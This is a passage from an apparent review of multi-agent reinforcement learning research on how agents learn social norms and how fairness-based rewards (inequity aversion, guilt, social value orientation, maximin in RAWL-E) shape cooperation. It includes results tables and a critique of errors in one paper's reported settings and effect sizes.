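The newcomer learned most of the five rules within 300 steps, while agents that learn norms from reward need millions. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. In some runs, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the cleaning kept the river from ever getting that dirty. It was least sure of the farmers' duty to pay, giving it an average probability of 40%. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to infer that no such duty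 existed.

When the experienced agents followed all five rules, the group's total reward kept rising and few apple fields dried out. Without the rules, the fields dried out quickly. The cleaning duties seem to have made the most difference. Bans on eating apples where few were left had little effect, perhaps because saving apples for later also left them uneaten.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether rules outlast the agents that hold them by giving six agents limited lifespans and replacing each one that died with a newcomer. A ban on overharvesting passed down the generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties did not pass on reliably even when they lived for 600, partly because a young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. In another experiment, three agents that started with no rules came to agree on some, many of them pointless, such as a ban on moving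 while facing east.

### How well current models learn hidden rules

Unlike the newcomer in that orchard, whose list included the correct rules from the start, the language models that Li and colleagues tested in NormGym had to work out an arbitrary rule without a list. Each model spent 200 steps in a simulated community of six to ten agents, at least one of which broke the rule and was publicly sanctioned. The model then carried its final belief about the rule into new episodes, where it could no longer revise that belief.

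Claude Opus 5 finished without a violation in 55.3% of trials but reached 95.7% of its goals, so it failed more often by breaking rules than by leaving tasks unfinished. GPT-5.6 Sol finished without a violation in 44.0% of trials, which rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule. The best human performance on each rule averaged 88.0%. Reinforcement learners trained separately on each rule for a million steps reached 13% at most.

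The models' beliefs improved most after they had broken the rule themselves, less after they saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but gave up the belief only after it was sanctioned itself. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, which raised its success on unfamiliar rules from 0% to 13.7% but did not make it noticeably better at learning from others' behaviour.

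### Why learning norms does not favour fair ones

David Hume argued that no statement about what people ought to do follows from statements about what they do. Norm learners face this gap because their only evidence about the rules is behaviour and punishment, which look the same whether a norm is fair or exploitative.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer considers 68 possible rules. One requires a farmer that has not paid anyone for ten steps to make a payment, and another requires the same of a cleaner. Cleaning earns no reward in itself, so payment by farmers could be a wage, while payment by cleaners would be closer to tribute. The newcomer gives both rules the same initial probability and updates it without regard to who gains, so it would come to accept either rule if it saw the group practising it.

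An exploitative norm may even be easier to infer. Self-interest explains why an agent picks apples but not why it gives them away, so a sacrifice is strong evidence of a rule. By this logic, the more the losers give up, the sooner a newcomer infers that a rule requires it. Once the newcomer complies, its own behaviour becomes evidence for the next one. The ban on overharvesting persisted after the agents that introduced it to the orchard were gone, and a ban that kept one group away from the best trees could persist in the same way.

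A norm can be rational to follow and still be exploitative. In the theory that Puelma Touzel restates, a norm is rational if the behavior it prescribes is the best reply to the behavior it describes in others. A rule that light drivers always wait for dark ones meets this definition.

People have related problems with norms. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* attributes much norm enforcement to a simple preference for the familiar, which makes people friendlier towards those who behave as expected. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* notes that people often follow norms they do not endorse. A robot that learned from their behaviour could help maintain a norm that most of them would rather drop. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* gives gender-role norms as an example of norms that do not always benefit society.

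NormGym tests whether agents obey rules, regardless of whether the rules are fair. Some of its rules assign doors or seats by social group, and a newcomer that ignored such a rule would fail the episode. This is reasonable for testing whether agents can learn unfamiliar rules, but a high score would not show that an agent could recognise an unfair rule.

Making agents worse at learning norms would not protect the losers. Such agents would miss fair rules too, and the weaker models in NormGym lengthened other agents' journeys and lowered their rewards. Weak learners could still learn to obey an exploitative rule if its beneficiaries punished them, since current models learn best from their own penalties. To recognise exploitation, an agent would need to know how well each member of the group does now and would do under a feasible alternative. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest building agents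 that follow learned rules in familiar situations and reason about the purpose of those rules in new ones, but they have not tested this.

Most of these experiments would not have detected an exploitative norm if one had formed. Of their main measures, only the equality index used by Perolat and colleagues shows how rewards were distributed.

| Experiments | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Aggression, joint hunting, payoffs |
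| Perolat and colleagues | Total reward, equality, sustainability, peace |
| Köster and colleagues | Total reward, learning of enforcement and compliance |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Total reward, agreement on one colour or one type of cleaning |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Total reward, share of fields dried out, rules learned |
| Li and colleagues | Task success, compliance, average reward of the other agents |

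In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's orchard, for instance, the total rose largely because some agents spent time cleaning the river. The farmers who owed these cleaners apples often failed to deliver them. The cleaners may still have gained, since a clean river meant more apples for everyone, but we can't tell from the total.

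## Rewards that include other agents' outcomes

The 12 learners in the orchard stripped it because each of them bore only a small part of the damage it did. An obvious remedy is to reward every agent for the group's results. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which compares several such rewards, includes a version that replaces each agent's reward with the group's average:

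r′ᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼ

An agent trained on the group's average reward loses reward when it harms the others, but it also gains reward when they do all the work. In a group of five, every apple raises everyone's reward by 0.2, whoever picks it, so an agent can hardly tell whether its own actions helped. Some agents learn to do very little, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, add that the group's reward may be private in practice, and that agents trained on it adapt too closely to their particular teammates. They therefore kept each agent's own reward and added a term for how it compares with the others' rewards.

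### Penalties for being ahead or behind

Hughes and colleagues took their formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 to explain why people in experiments turn down unequal outcomes:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The α term penalises an agent for having less than others and works like envy. The β term penalises it for having more and works like guilt. The best reported results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. If four agents with 14, 8, 4 and 2 points had both penalties at these values, the richest agent's reward would fall only to about 13.5, while the poorest agent's would fall to about −31.

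Agents in these games rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Even a small β matters because each reward counts over many steps. If the totals faded by 5% per step, a single apple's contributions to them would sum to 20 over time. With β = 0.05, an agent ahead of all the others would then lose 20 × 0.05 = 1 in penalties for that apple, which equals the reward it got from the apple.

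The researchers trained groups of five in Clean Up and in Harvest, an orchard game where an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. In Clean Up, guilt led two of the five agents to clean consistently, and the group collected many apples. Envy made no difference. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent could keep the orchard alive by fining the others for overharvesting, though the group lost a large part of its reward to the fines.

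Cleaning the river gives the others more apples, which soon reduces a guilty agent's penalty. Leaving an apple on the tree has a much less predictable effect on the gap between agents. Fines can teach agents to stop taking apples, but they don't make cleaning more rewarding. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. The penalties therefore seem to work because they arrive long before an agent could learn from the damage itself.

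### Guilt at the crossroads

The crossroads simulation of Mashayekhi and colleagues belongs to a framework called Cha, which uses only the guilt half of the formula. Once the cars on the quieter road had learned to wait, the researchers gave each car i a penalty for going ahead of a car j that had suffered much more delay:

δ = −β × max(fⱼ − fᵢ − c, 0)

Here f is the total cost of a car's waiting so far, c = 4 is the difference in cost a car tolerates, and β = 0.5. If the waiting car has a cost of 6 and the other has 0, the other car's estimate for going drops by 1 when it goes ahead. After enough such encounters, its estimate for stopping is higher, and it gives way whenever the difference exceeds 4.

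The cars took about 11,000 time steps to learn this exception. The number of cars delayed by six steps, the longest delay, then fell from 650 to 425. Among the 3,515 cars that waited at least four steps, total delay fell by about 2.6%. Guilt made the norm less harsh for the worst-off cars, but cars on the quieter road still did most of the waiting.

Cha also beat a standard system of sensor-controlled traffic lights, with an average crossing time of 20.0 steps against 24.5. That comparison tests the whole framework, so it is weak evidence of how much guilt contributed.

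### Guilt measured in people

Researchers usually choose the weight of a social penalty by trial and error. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure it. They used data from 40 people who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and rated their happiness during the task. They defined guilt as the extra drop in happiness when a partner did badly because of the participant's choice rather than the partner's own. The estimate was 1.118, but with a standard error of 7.39 (p = 0.44), it was not significantly different from zero. Mehta and Shah treat the figure as a starting assumption.

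They then trained two agents that took turns choosing for both. Leaving out a scaling factor, the one choosing received

r − w × max(E − r_p, 0)

after a risky choice, where r is its own payoff, r_p its partner's, E the lottery's average payoff and w the weight of guilt.

| Weight of guilt | Safe choices | Total reward | Gap between the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20.4 | 2.2 |
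| 1 | 40% | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| 1.118 | 46% | 18.4 | 1.6 |

People had chosen the safe option 48% of the time, so the measured weight came closest to this rate. But with only one training run per weight, the difference between 1 and 1.118 could be due to chance.

Total reward fell by 19% between the first row and the last, but most of the drop seems to come from the guilt penalty itself. Agents with a weight of 0.5 made almost the same choices as selfish agents, but their total reward was 2.3 lower, which is close to their guilt penalties of 2.1. With the penalties added back, total reward fell by about 6%.

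The formula should cause some loss, because it counts a partner's bad luck but not its good luck. Suppose a lottery pays each agent 30 or 0 with equal chances, and the safe option pays each 12. A selfish agent takes the lottery, which averages 15. For an agent with a guilt weight of 1.118, the lottery is worth only 15 − 1.118 × 7.5 = 6.6, so it takes the safe option. Its partner then gets 12 instead of an average of 15, which benefits the partner only if it dislikes risk.

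### A target for each agent

Penalties for gaps push all agents towards equality, but designers can also give each agent its own target. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide outcomes between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle. They describe the current division by

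θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

and give the agent

u = r − w × |θ* − θ|

where θ* is its target. A target of 0° means keeping all the reward, 45° means having as much as the others do on average, and 90° means leaving everything to them. If four agents have 14, 8, 4 and 2, the richest is at 18° and the poorest at 77°.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Clean Up or a version of Harvest. The agents in each population had either identical or mixed targets. They measured equality as one minus the Gini index.

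| Targets | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of pure altruists had the highest total reward in Harvest but one of the least equal outcomes in either game. When every agent tries to leave the reward to the others, somebody still has to collect it, and a few agents specialised in doing so. Agents that all aimed for equal shares collected almost nothing in Clean Up, possibly because they can meet that target by all having equally little.

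McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the good results of the mixed populations. But they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so those in the last row may come from the average target rather than the mixture. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing made little difference to the totals. A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), says the effect of such diversity on how agents cope with unfamiliar partners is still under-explored.

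### How a sum can sacrifice a few

Agents can also judge norms by their effect on others. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) simulates agents that decide whether to ring their owner's phone. Each agent stores if-then rules, learns each rule's value, and creates new rules by recombining and altering successful ones. In "pragmatic" societies, agents value a rule by the summed payoffs of everyone it affects (the owner, the caller and the people nearby). Selfish agents count only their owner's payoff.

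Some agents could justify a decision by citing the rules behind it, and people nearby accepted the decision if their own agents would have made the same one. In pragmatic societies of this kind, 91% of agents adopted the rule of always ringing. Selfish agents also rang for urgent calls but ignored casual calls from strangers.

Owners dislike those casual calls, so they lose 1.5 when the phone rings and gain 1.5 when it doesn't. In a meeting or a library, each person nearby gains 1 if the agent does what they expect and loses 1 if it doesn't. Suppose two people are nearby and the agent gives each person's payoff full weight.

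| Casual call from a stranger | Owner | Caller | Two people nearby | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings, as they expect | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Stays silent, though they expect it to ring | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Stays silent, as they expect | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 3 |

Once people expect the phone to ring, ringing gives a higher sum than silence, although it leaves the owner worse off. The sum would be higher still if people expected silence, but no agent can change that expectation alone.

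Unlike the losers under an exploitative norm, this owner would do better if only their agent broke the rule. The agent follows the rule only because its designers made it count other people's payoffs. Because everyone both makes and receives calls, the burden may also even out, unless some people get far more calls from strangers than others.

A sum of agents' rewards ignores how gains and losses are distributed. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthy person who has to donate a kidney to a stranger. The donation saves the stranger's life, which outweighs the donor's loss, so the total rises, but most people would find the demand unfair.

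### Welfare functions that limit the sacrifice

Designers can replace the sum with a formula that gives more weight to those who have less. In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) require a fair welfare function to treat everyone alike, to rise when somebody gains and nobody loses, and to rise when a richer person gives something to a poorer one and remains the richer of the two. A plain sum lacks the last property because such a transfer leaves it unchanged.

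One function that passes is the generalised Gini function, which ranks outcomes from lowest to highest and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. Zimmer and colleagues used weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Another is proportional fairness, the sum of the logarithms of all outcomes.

Suppose ten agents have 10 points each, and a new norm would raise nine of them to 11 at the expense of the tenth. The table shows roughly how much the tenth agent could lose before the norm scored worse than the status quo under each formula.

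| Formula | Largest loss it accepts |
|---|---|
| Sum | 9 |
| Proportional fairness | 5.8 |
| Generalised Gini, with halving weights | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 |

The last row is the maximin principle, which Woodgate and colleagues use to guide their agents. Proportional fairness would still let the tenth agent lose more than half its points if the others gained one each, so a "fair" welfare function can allow a few agents to be sacrificed.

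Zimmer and colleagues gave each agent two neural networks. The first learns to earn reward for the agent, and the second takes the first network's output as input and learns to raise the welfare function. Training shifts gradually from the first to the second, because an agent must know how to earn reward before it can share. In one test, ten agents collected resources that made them bigger and faster, so an early lead tended to grow. Agents with two networks achieved a higher total and a more equal outcome than agents with one.

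In another test, nine agents controlled the traffic lights on a small street grid. Selfish agents, each minimising the queue at its own crossing, did worse overall than a fixed timetable. Agents using the generalised Gini function had the lowest waiting times. Fairness reduced waiting overall because a queue at one crossing affects the others. Proportional fairness could not be used because waiting times count as negative rewards, and negative numbers have no logarithm.

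### Combining self-interest, the total and equality

Dong, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (2025), build on a framework from 2024 that combines three goals:

J = J_own + λᵤ J_average + λₑ J_equal

Dong and colleagues call the first part, the agent's own long-run reward, egoism, and the second, the group's average, utilitarianism. They call the third part egalitarianism, which is minus the average squared gap between each agent's reward and the group average. Researchers define egalitarianism in different ways. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), for example, defines egalitarian welfare as the outcome of the worst-off agent. The squared gap counts turn-taking as unequal because it compares the agents' rewards at every step, not their totals.

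In the 2024 version, each agent learned from its own reward, while a central "federation" used all agents' experience to train one policy for high average reward and another for equal rewards. A penalty kept each agent's policy close to these two. The 2025 version let agents opt out. Dong and colleagues also tested a variant without the central federation, in which agents shared what they had learned within local groups.

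In three games about sharing resources, purely selfish learners and the voluntary federation had the highest total rewards in the main comparison. Even agents trained to raise the average reward did worse. In Clean Up and Harvest, both new versions had higher total rewards than the alternatives, including inequity aversion, and kept inequality low. Agents trained on the minimum reward failed to learn an efficient policy in those two games. A good measure of fairness can be a poor training signal, because the minimum changes only when the worst-off agent's reward does.

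### What a selfish newcomer can gain

All these methods require information about other agents, but only some need a central controller.

| Method | What an agent must know | Central controller |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | Every agent's recent rewards | No |
| Cha (Mashayekhi and colleagues) | The accumulated waiting cost of the car it meets | No |
| Measured guilt (Mehta and Shah) | Its partner's payoff | No |
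| Social value orientation (McKee and colleagues) | The average reward of the others | No |
| Summed payoffs (Agrawal and colleagues) | The payoffs of everyone its decision affects | No |
| Fair welfare functions (Zimmer and colleagues) | Its neighbours' expected outcomes, plus learning signals from other agents during training | Not while acting; one version also trains without central coordination |
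| Combined goals (Dong and colleagues) | Shared policies, or what its local group has learned | Yes, except in the local version |

Agents that care about others can be easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because guilt solved Clean Up only when most of the group had it. Suppose a guilty agent cleans the river while a selfish newcomer eats the apples. The guilty agent earns less than the newcomer, so it has no guilt penalty, and without the envy term its reward doesn't discourage it from continuing to earn less. An envious agent has a reason to fine the newcomer, but the fines also lower the group's total reward.

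A selfish car benefits from Cha even without lying, because other cars give way when it has waited much longer than they have, and it never has to give way in return. Mashayekhi and colleagues assume that cars report their waits truthfully, so a selfish car could gain more by exaggerating. Agents that optimise a fair welfare function also rely on what their neighbours report, so an agent that understated its success would seem worse off than it was. Zimmer and colleagues had no reason to test this, because they assume that a single designer controls all the agents.

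McKee and colleagues' mixed populations provide some direct evidence of exploitation. In one Clean Up population with an average target of 75°, agents with higher targets cleaned more, and the others tended to earn more relative to them. In Agrawal and colleagues' mixed societies, a quarter of the agents were selfish, and the norm of always ringing narrowed to ringing for urgent calls and calls from people the phone's owner knew. Agrawal and colleagues report only society-wide averages, so we can't tell how much the selfish agents gained from the others' consideration. Mehta and Shah's lottery could not reveal this kind of exploitation, because any choice by one agent gives both the same payoff on average.

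Dong and colleagues' results look more encouraging, since agents that stayed out of the federation earned less than those that joined. But agents that stayed out also missed the benefits of pooled training, and a selfish agent might do better by joining and then exploiting the others. Dong and colleagues leave measuring that risk to future work.

How easily a newcomer can exploit an agent also depends on how the agent counts others' outcomes. Xu and colleagues use logarithms:

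uᵢ = log Rᵢ + α Σ log Rⱼ, summed over the other agents

where Rᵢ is agent i's own outcome and α is the weight it gives to the others. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. By their formula, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once α reaches log(4/3)/log(3/1), or about 0.26. If agents added up plain outcomes instead, α would have to reach 0.5.

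With plain outcomes and any α above 0.5, an agent does best to cooperate even with a partner that always defects, so it keeps getting 1 while the partner gets 4. With logarithms, it does best to defect against such a partner unless α is at least 1, because its own drop from 2 to 1 changes the logarithm by as much as the partner's rise from 2 to 4. Agents with an α between 0.26 and 1 can therefore cooperate with each other without being exploited in this game. However, two of them can also get stuck in mutual defection, since neither gains by being the first to cooperate.

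## Agents rewarded for helping the worst-off

Woodgate and colleagues built the maximin principle into the reward of a norm-learning agent, RAWL-E, named after John Rawls, to keep agents from sacrificing one member of the group for a higher total. They took the principle from ethics because agents that learn only from existing behaviour can't tell a fair norm from an exploitative one.

### How a RAWL-E agent works

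A RAWL-E agent has an interaction module that chooses actions, an ethics module that evaluates how those actions affect the worst-off agent, and a norms module that records habits.

The interaction module is a deep Q-network, an ordinary reinforcement learner. Its neural network takes in the agent's health and berries, the distance to the nearest berry, and the well-being of every agent in the group. It uses these to estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring. After training, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

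The ethics module compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after the action, and produces a self-directed sanction F, which the agent adds to its reward from the environment:

- F = 0.4 if the minimum has risen
- F = 0 if it has not changed
- F = −0.4 if it has fallen

Woodgate and colleagues compare the bonus to the happiness of helping and the penalty to guilt. Only the direction of the change matters, so an agent earns the same 0.4 whether it rescues a starving neighbour or barely improves the neighbour's position.

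Their description of the experiments gives a slightly different rule, in which an agent gets −0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but chose another action, and 0 if it had no way to raise it. The two versions can give different rewards because agents lose health at every step. Under the formula, the minimum falls whenever the worst-off agent goes a step without a new berry, so even an agent with nothing to give would be penalized, whereas the rule described in words would give it 0.

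The norms module scores each habit, stored as an if-then rule, by

fitness = number of uses × r′ × λ^age

where r′ is the reward including the sanction and λ makes old habits fade. A habit of throwing berries that an agent has used 10 times for a reward of 0.9 outranks an equally old habit of eating that it has used 20 times for 0.4, because 9 is more than 8. Every ten steps, the module deletes the least fit rules if it has stored too many.

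The module also keeps the group's list of shared norms, but this list doesn't affect what the agents do, because the network chooses actions without using it and no agent punishes another for breaking a norm on it. Woodgate and colleagues state their hypotheses as claims about the effects of the emerging norms, but any difference in outcomes comes from the changed rewards, and the norms describe the behaviour that those rewards produced.

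### Two berry gardens

Four agents share a grid with 12 berries. At each step, an agent can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent, and it automatically picks any berry it can reach at its location. Whenever an agent eats a berry, a new one grows at a random spot. An episode ends after 50 steps, or earlier if all four agents die.

In the allotment harvest, each agent can pick berries only on its own plot, and some plots have more berries than others. In the capabilities harvest, agents roam a smaller grid freely, but short agents can see only the berries on the ground and tall agents can see only those in the trees. In both, an agent that finds too few berries depends on others to throw it some.

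Woodgate and colleagues measure well-being as the number of steps an agent could survive on its health and the berries it carries:

well-being = (health + 0.1 × berries carried) / 0.01

A berry adds 0.1 to the health of the agent that eats it, and agents lose 0.01 health per step, so each berry is worth ten steps of life. Throwing a berry moves ten steps of life from one agent to another, so total well-being stays the same. Eating does not change well-being, since the agent gains in health what it loses in stored food. An agent can therefore raise the minimum well-being by throwing a berry to the worst-off agent, or by picking a berry if it is the worst-off.

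### What the rewards favour

The baseline agents are the same learners without the ethics module. Woodgate and colleagues gave RAWL-E agents smaller rewards for picking and eating, so that they would not do better just because they received more reward.

| Event | Baseline agent | RAWL-E agent |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Eats a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throws a berry to another agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
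| Raises the minimum | 0 | 0.4 |
| Could have raised the minimum but did not | 0 | −0.4 |
| Survives the episode | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dies | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose an agent holds a berry, and throwing it to a hungry neighbour would raise the minimum. A baseline agent gets 1.0 for eating the berry and 0.5 for throwing it. A RAWL-E agent gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for eating it and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing it, so the immediate advantage of 0.5 switches from eating to throwing. When a RAWL-E agent cannot raise the minimum, it gets 0.8 for eating and 0.5 for throwing, so it has no reason to give berries away indiscriminately.

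With a sanction of size ξ, helping brings more immediate reward than eating if

0.5 + ξ > 0.8 − ξ

which holds for any ξ above 0.15. The chosen value of 0.4 clears this easily, but only because the environment already pays 0.5 for throwing. Without that payment, a helpful throw would bring 0.4, exactly as much as eating the berry, and the agent would be indifferent between them. The ethics module and the flat payment for throwing tip the choice together.

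### Fairer shares in both gardens

After training, Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 test episodes for each kind of society in each garden.

| Measure | Allotments: baseline | Allotments: RAWL-E | Capabilities: baseline | Capabilities: RAWL-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Minimum well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
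| Survival in steps | 47.4 | 48.2 | 38.1 | 40.5 |
| Fewest berries eaten by one agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |

On the allotments, inequality halved and minimum well-being rose by 51%. The combined well-being of the other three agents also rose, from about 44 to 49. In the capabilities harvest, minimum well-being rose by 32% while the combined well-being of the other three stayed at about 29, so the worst-off agent received practically all of the gain. Woodgate and colleagues suggest the effects were weaker in the harvest because agents in its smaller garden had to get around one another to reach berries.

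Survival improved significantly in both gardens, but by less than one step on the allotments and about two and a half steps in the capabilities harvest. The researchers classify both effects as negligible.

RAWL-E agents also threw more berries than baseline agents. On the allotments, they used their throwing norms 41.9 times on average, compared with 26.3 for the baseline. In the capabilities harvest, the averages were 26.6 and 14.6. One of these norms was to throw a berry when the agent had high health and a medium supply of berries and a neighbour had low well-being. Woodgate and colleagues also report that the norms had higher fitness in RAWL-E societies. This is weaker evidence because fitness includes the sanction, so a helpful throw scores higher for a RAWL-E agent even if it throws no more often than a baseline agent.

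When the researchers merged rules that led to the same action, they found a simpler norm in the RAWL-E societies of throwing a berry whenever health was high. They interpret its generality as a sign that agents cooperated in a wider range of situations. But the norm doesn't depend on whether anyone needs the berry, so it describes generosity without particular attention to the worst-off.

### Did the agents eat more?

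Throws only move well-being between agents, so the higher total on the allotments must have another source. Agents may have picked more berries or lived longer. Sharing could also have kept the garden productive, because a new berry grows when an agent eats one but not when an agent carries one. Woodgate and colleagues cite higher consumption as a sign of improved social welfare, but by their own tests, neither the total number of berries eaten nor the number eaten by the agent that ate least differed significantly in either garden.

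These tests are hard to interpret. On the allotments, total consumption differed by 1.66 berries, with standard deviations of about 12. If each of the 2,000 episodes had given one observation per society, that difference would be more than four times its standard error, and so significant. The tests more likely used the running totals at each of the 50 steps, averaged over episodes, which is what the researchers say their consumption graph shows. A count that rises evenly from 0 to 38 has a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 11, close to the reported values of 18.94 and 11.35.

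If so, the baseline agents had eaten about 38 berries by the end of an episode, and 18.94 is an average over its course. Successive running totals are not independent, so the test can't establish whether RAWL-E agents ate more. The same doubt applies to the tests on total and minimum well-being, which the researchers also graphed step by step. The difference in minimum well-being is still too large to dismiss as chance variation between test episodes. However, the researchers report no repeated training runs, so the results do not show how much the outcome would vary if they retrained the agents.

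### Health values that rule out starvation

Some of the printed settings are incompatible with the results. Agents start with a health of 5.0 and lose 0.01 per step, so an agent that never ate would still have 4.5 after 50 steps and could not starve. Yet an episode ends early only when all four agents have died, and baseline societies in the capabilities harvest lasted 38 steps on average.

The reported levels of well-being do not fit the formula either. It gives an agent 5.0/0.01 = 500 steps to live at the start and at least 450 at the end, so four agents would have a total of at least 1,800, but the reported totals are between 35 and 60. Agents also need a health of 0.6 to throw a berry, a requirement that would never matter if health stayed above 4.5.

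Woodgate and colleagues list other values they tried, including a loss of 0.1 per step, but even at that rate an unfed agent would live until step 50. The agents must have started with less health, lost it faster, or lost it in some way that the paper doesn't describe. The published conference version has the same starting health and rate of loss. The code is public and should show which values the simulations used. An error in the printed settings would not by itself change which society did better, provided the simulations used the same settings for both. But readers can't reproduce the figures from the paper alone.

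The effect sizes for norms are also wrong. The researchers use Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two means by the pooled standard deviation. For the use of throwing norms in the capabilities harvest, the means are 14.61 and 26.58 and the standard deviations 16.4 and 20.54, which gives

d = (26.58 − 14.61) / 18.6 = 0.64

| Throwing norms | Printed effect size | Effect size from the printed means |
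|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: fitness | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Capabilities: uses | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Allotments: fitness | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Allotments: uses | 0.26 | 0.54 |

These calculations assume samples of equal size, but unequal samples would not produce the printed figures either. Three of the four errors make the effect look smaller than it was, so correcting them would strengthen the claim that RAWL-E agents share more. The main effect sizes for inequality, minimum well-being and total well-being on the allotments do follow from the printed means. The text also misprints the baseline's total well-being on the allotments as 20.60 instead of 51.50.

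### Why the baseline does not show exploitation

Woodgate and colleagues start from the claim that norms may exploit some agents when all agents are solely self-interested. Woodgate (2025) repeats this claim in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* as a motive for the research. The experiment can't test it, because the baseline agents, which their designers call cooperative, receive a reward of 0.5 for every berry they throw to someone else. The study therefore compares a flat reward for giving with a reward that depends on whether giving helps the worst-off.

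A cooperative baseline is a demanding test of the narrower claim that maximin makes outcomes fairer. Agents that got no reward for throwing would probably have shared less, and RAWL-E might have outperformed them by more. But finding out what self-interest does in these gardens would require a third society with no reward for throwing.

The baseline's inequality is also not exploitation. An agent on a poor allotment has less because its land produces less, and nobody takes its berries or lives off its work. It would not be exploited in Roemer's sense either, since the agents on richer allotments would lose nothing if it left with only its own allotment.

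A further control would separate the effect of the sanction from that of the lower rewards for picking and eating. A baseline agent's reward for throwing a berry is half its reward for eating one, but for a RAWL-E agent the ratio is 63% even before the sanction, so some of the extra throwing may come from the lower rewards alone.

Every agent in both societies can see everyone's well-being, so RAWL-E's advantage does not come from better information. Outside a simulation, an agent could attract berries by hiding its own or by no longer picking any. Once it became the worst-off, its neighbours would receive a reward of 0.9 for each berry they threw to it that raised the minimum well-being. Woodgate and colleagues tested only societies whose agents were all of the same kind, so they did not test whether other agents would exploit the helpers.

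Exploitative norms last because no agent can improve matters by changing alone. This is true of the 70–30 norm in Axtell and colleagues' bargaining model, but not of the berry gardens, where one generous agent can raise the minimum with a single throw. The table applies the ethics module's formula to the bargaining game, starting from payoffs of 70 for the dark agent and 30 for the light one.

| Change from the 70–30 norm | Dark agent gets | Light agent gets | Minimum | Sanction |
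|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark agent asks for 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Light agent asks for 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Both ask for 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.4 |

A dark agent that asks for less gets no bonus, because the light agent still asks for only 30. A light agent that asks for an equal share gets a penalty for causing a dispute. The sanction rewards the fair norm only if both agents switch at the same time, and it gives the light agent another reason to keep the unfair one. Maximin could still help prevent an unfair norm from forming while agents are trying out different demands, but RAWL-E's success in the gardens does not show that maximin could end one.

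### Comparing maximin with other principles

The RAWL-E experiments compared maximin with only one alternative. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) compares five kinds of society in a similar garden. Each agent can pick berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Agents can again throw berries to one another, and an episode lasts up to 200 steps.

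Egoistic agents learn from the environment's reward alone. Three other kinds add a self-directed sanction that depends on whether things have improved by one principle:

- utilitarian agents look at the sum of everyone's well-being
- maximin agents look at the lowest well-being
- egalitarian agents look at the sum of all distances from the group's average, Σ |uᵢ − μ|, which should fall

The fifth kind, PriENE, adds the mean of all these sanctions to its reward. The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes, with outcomes measured in berries.

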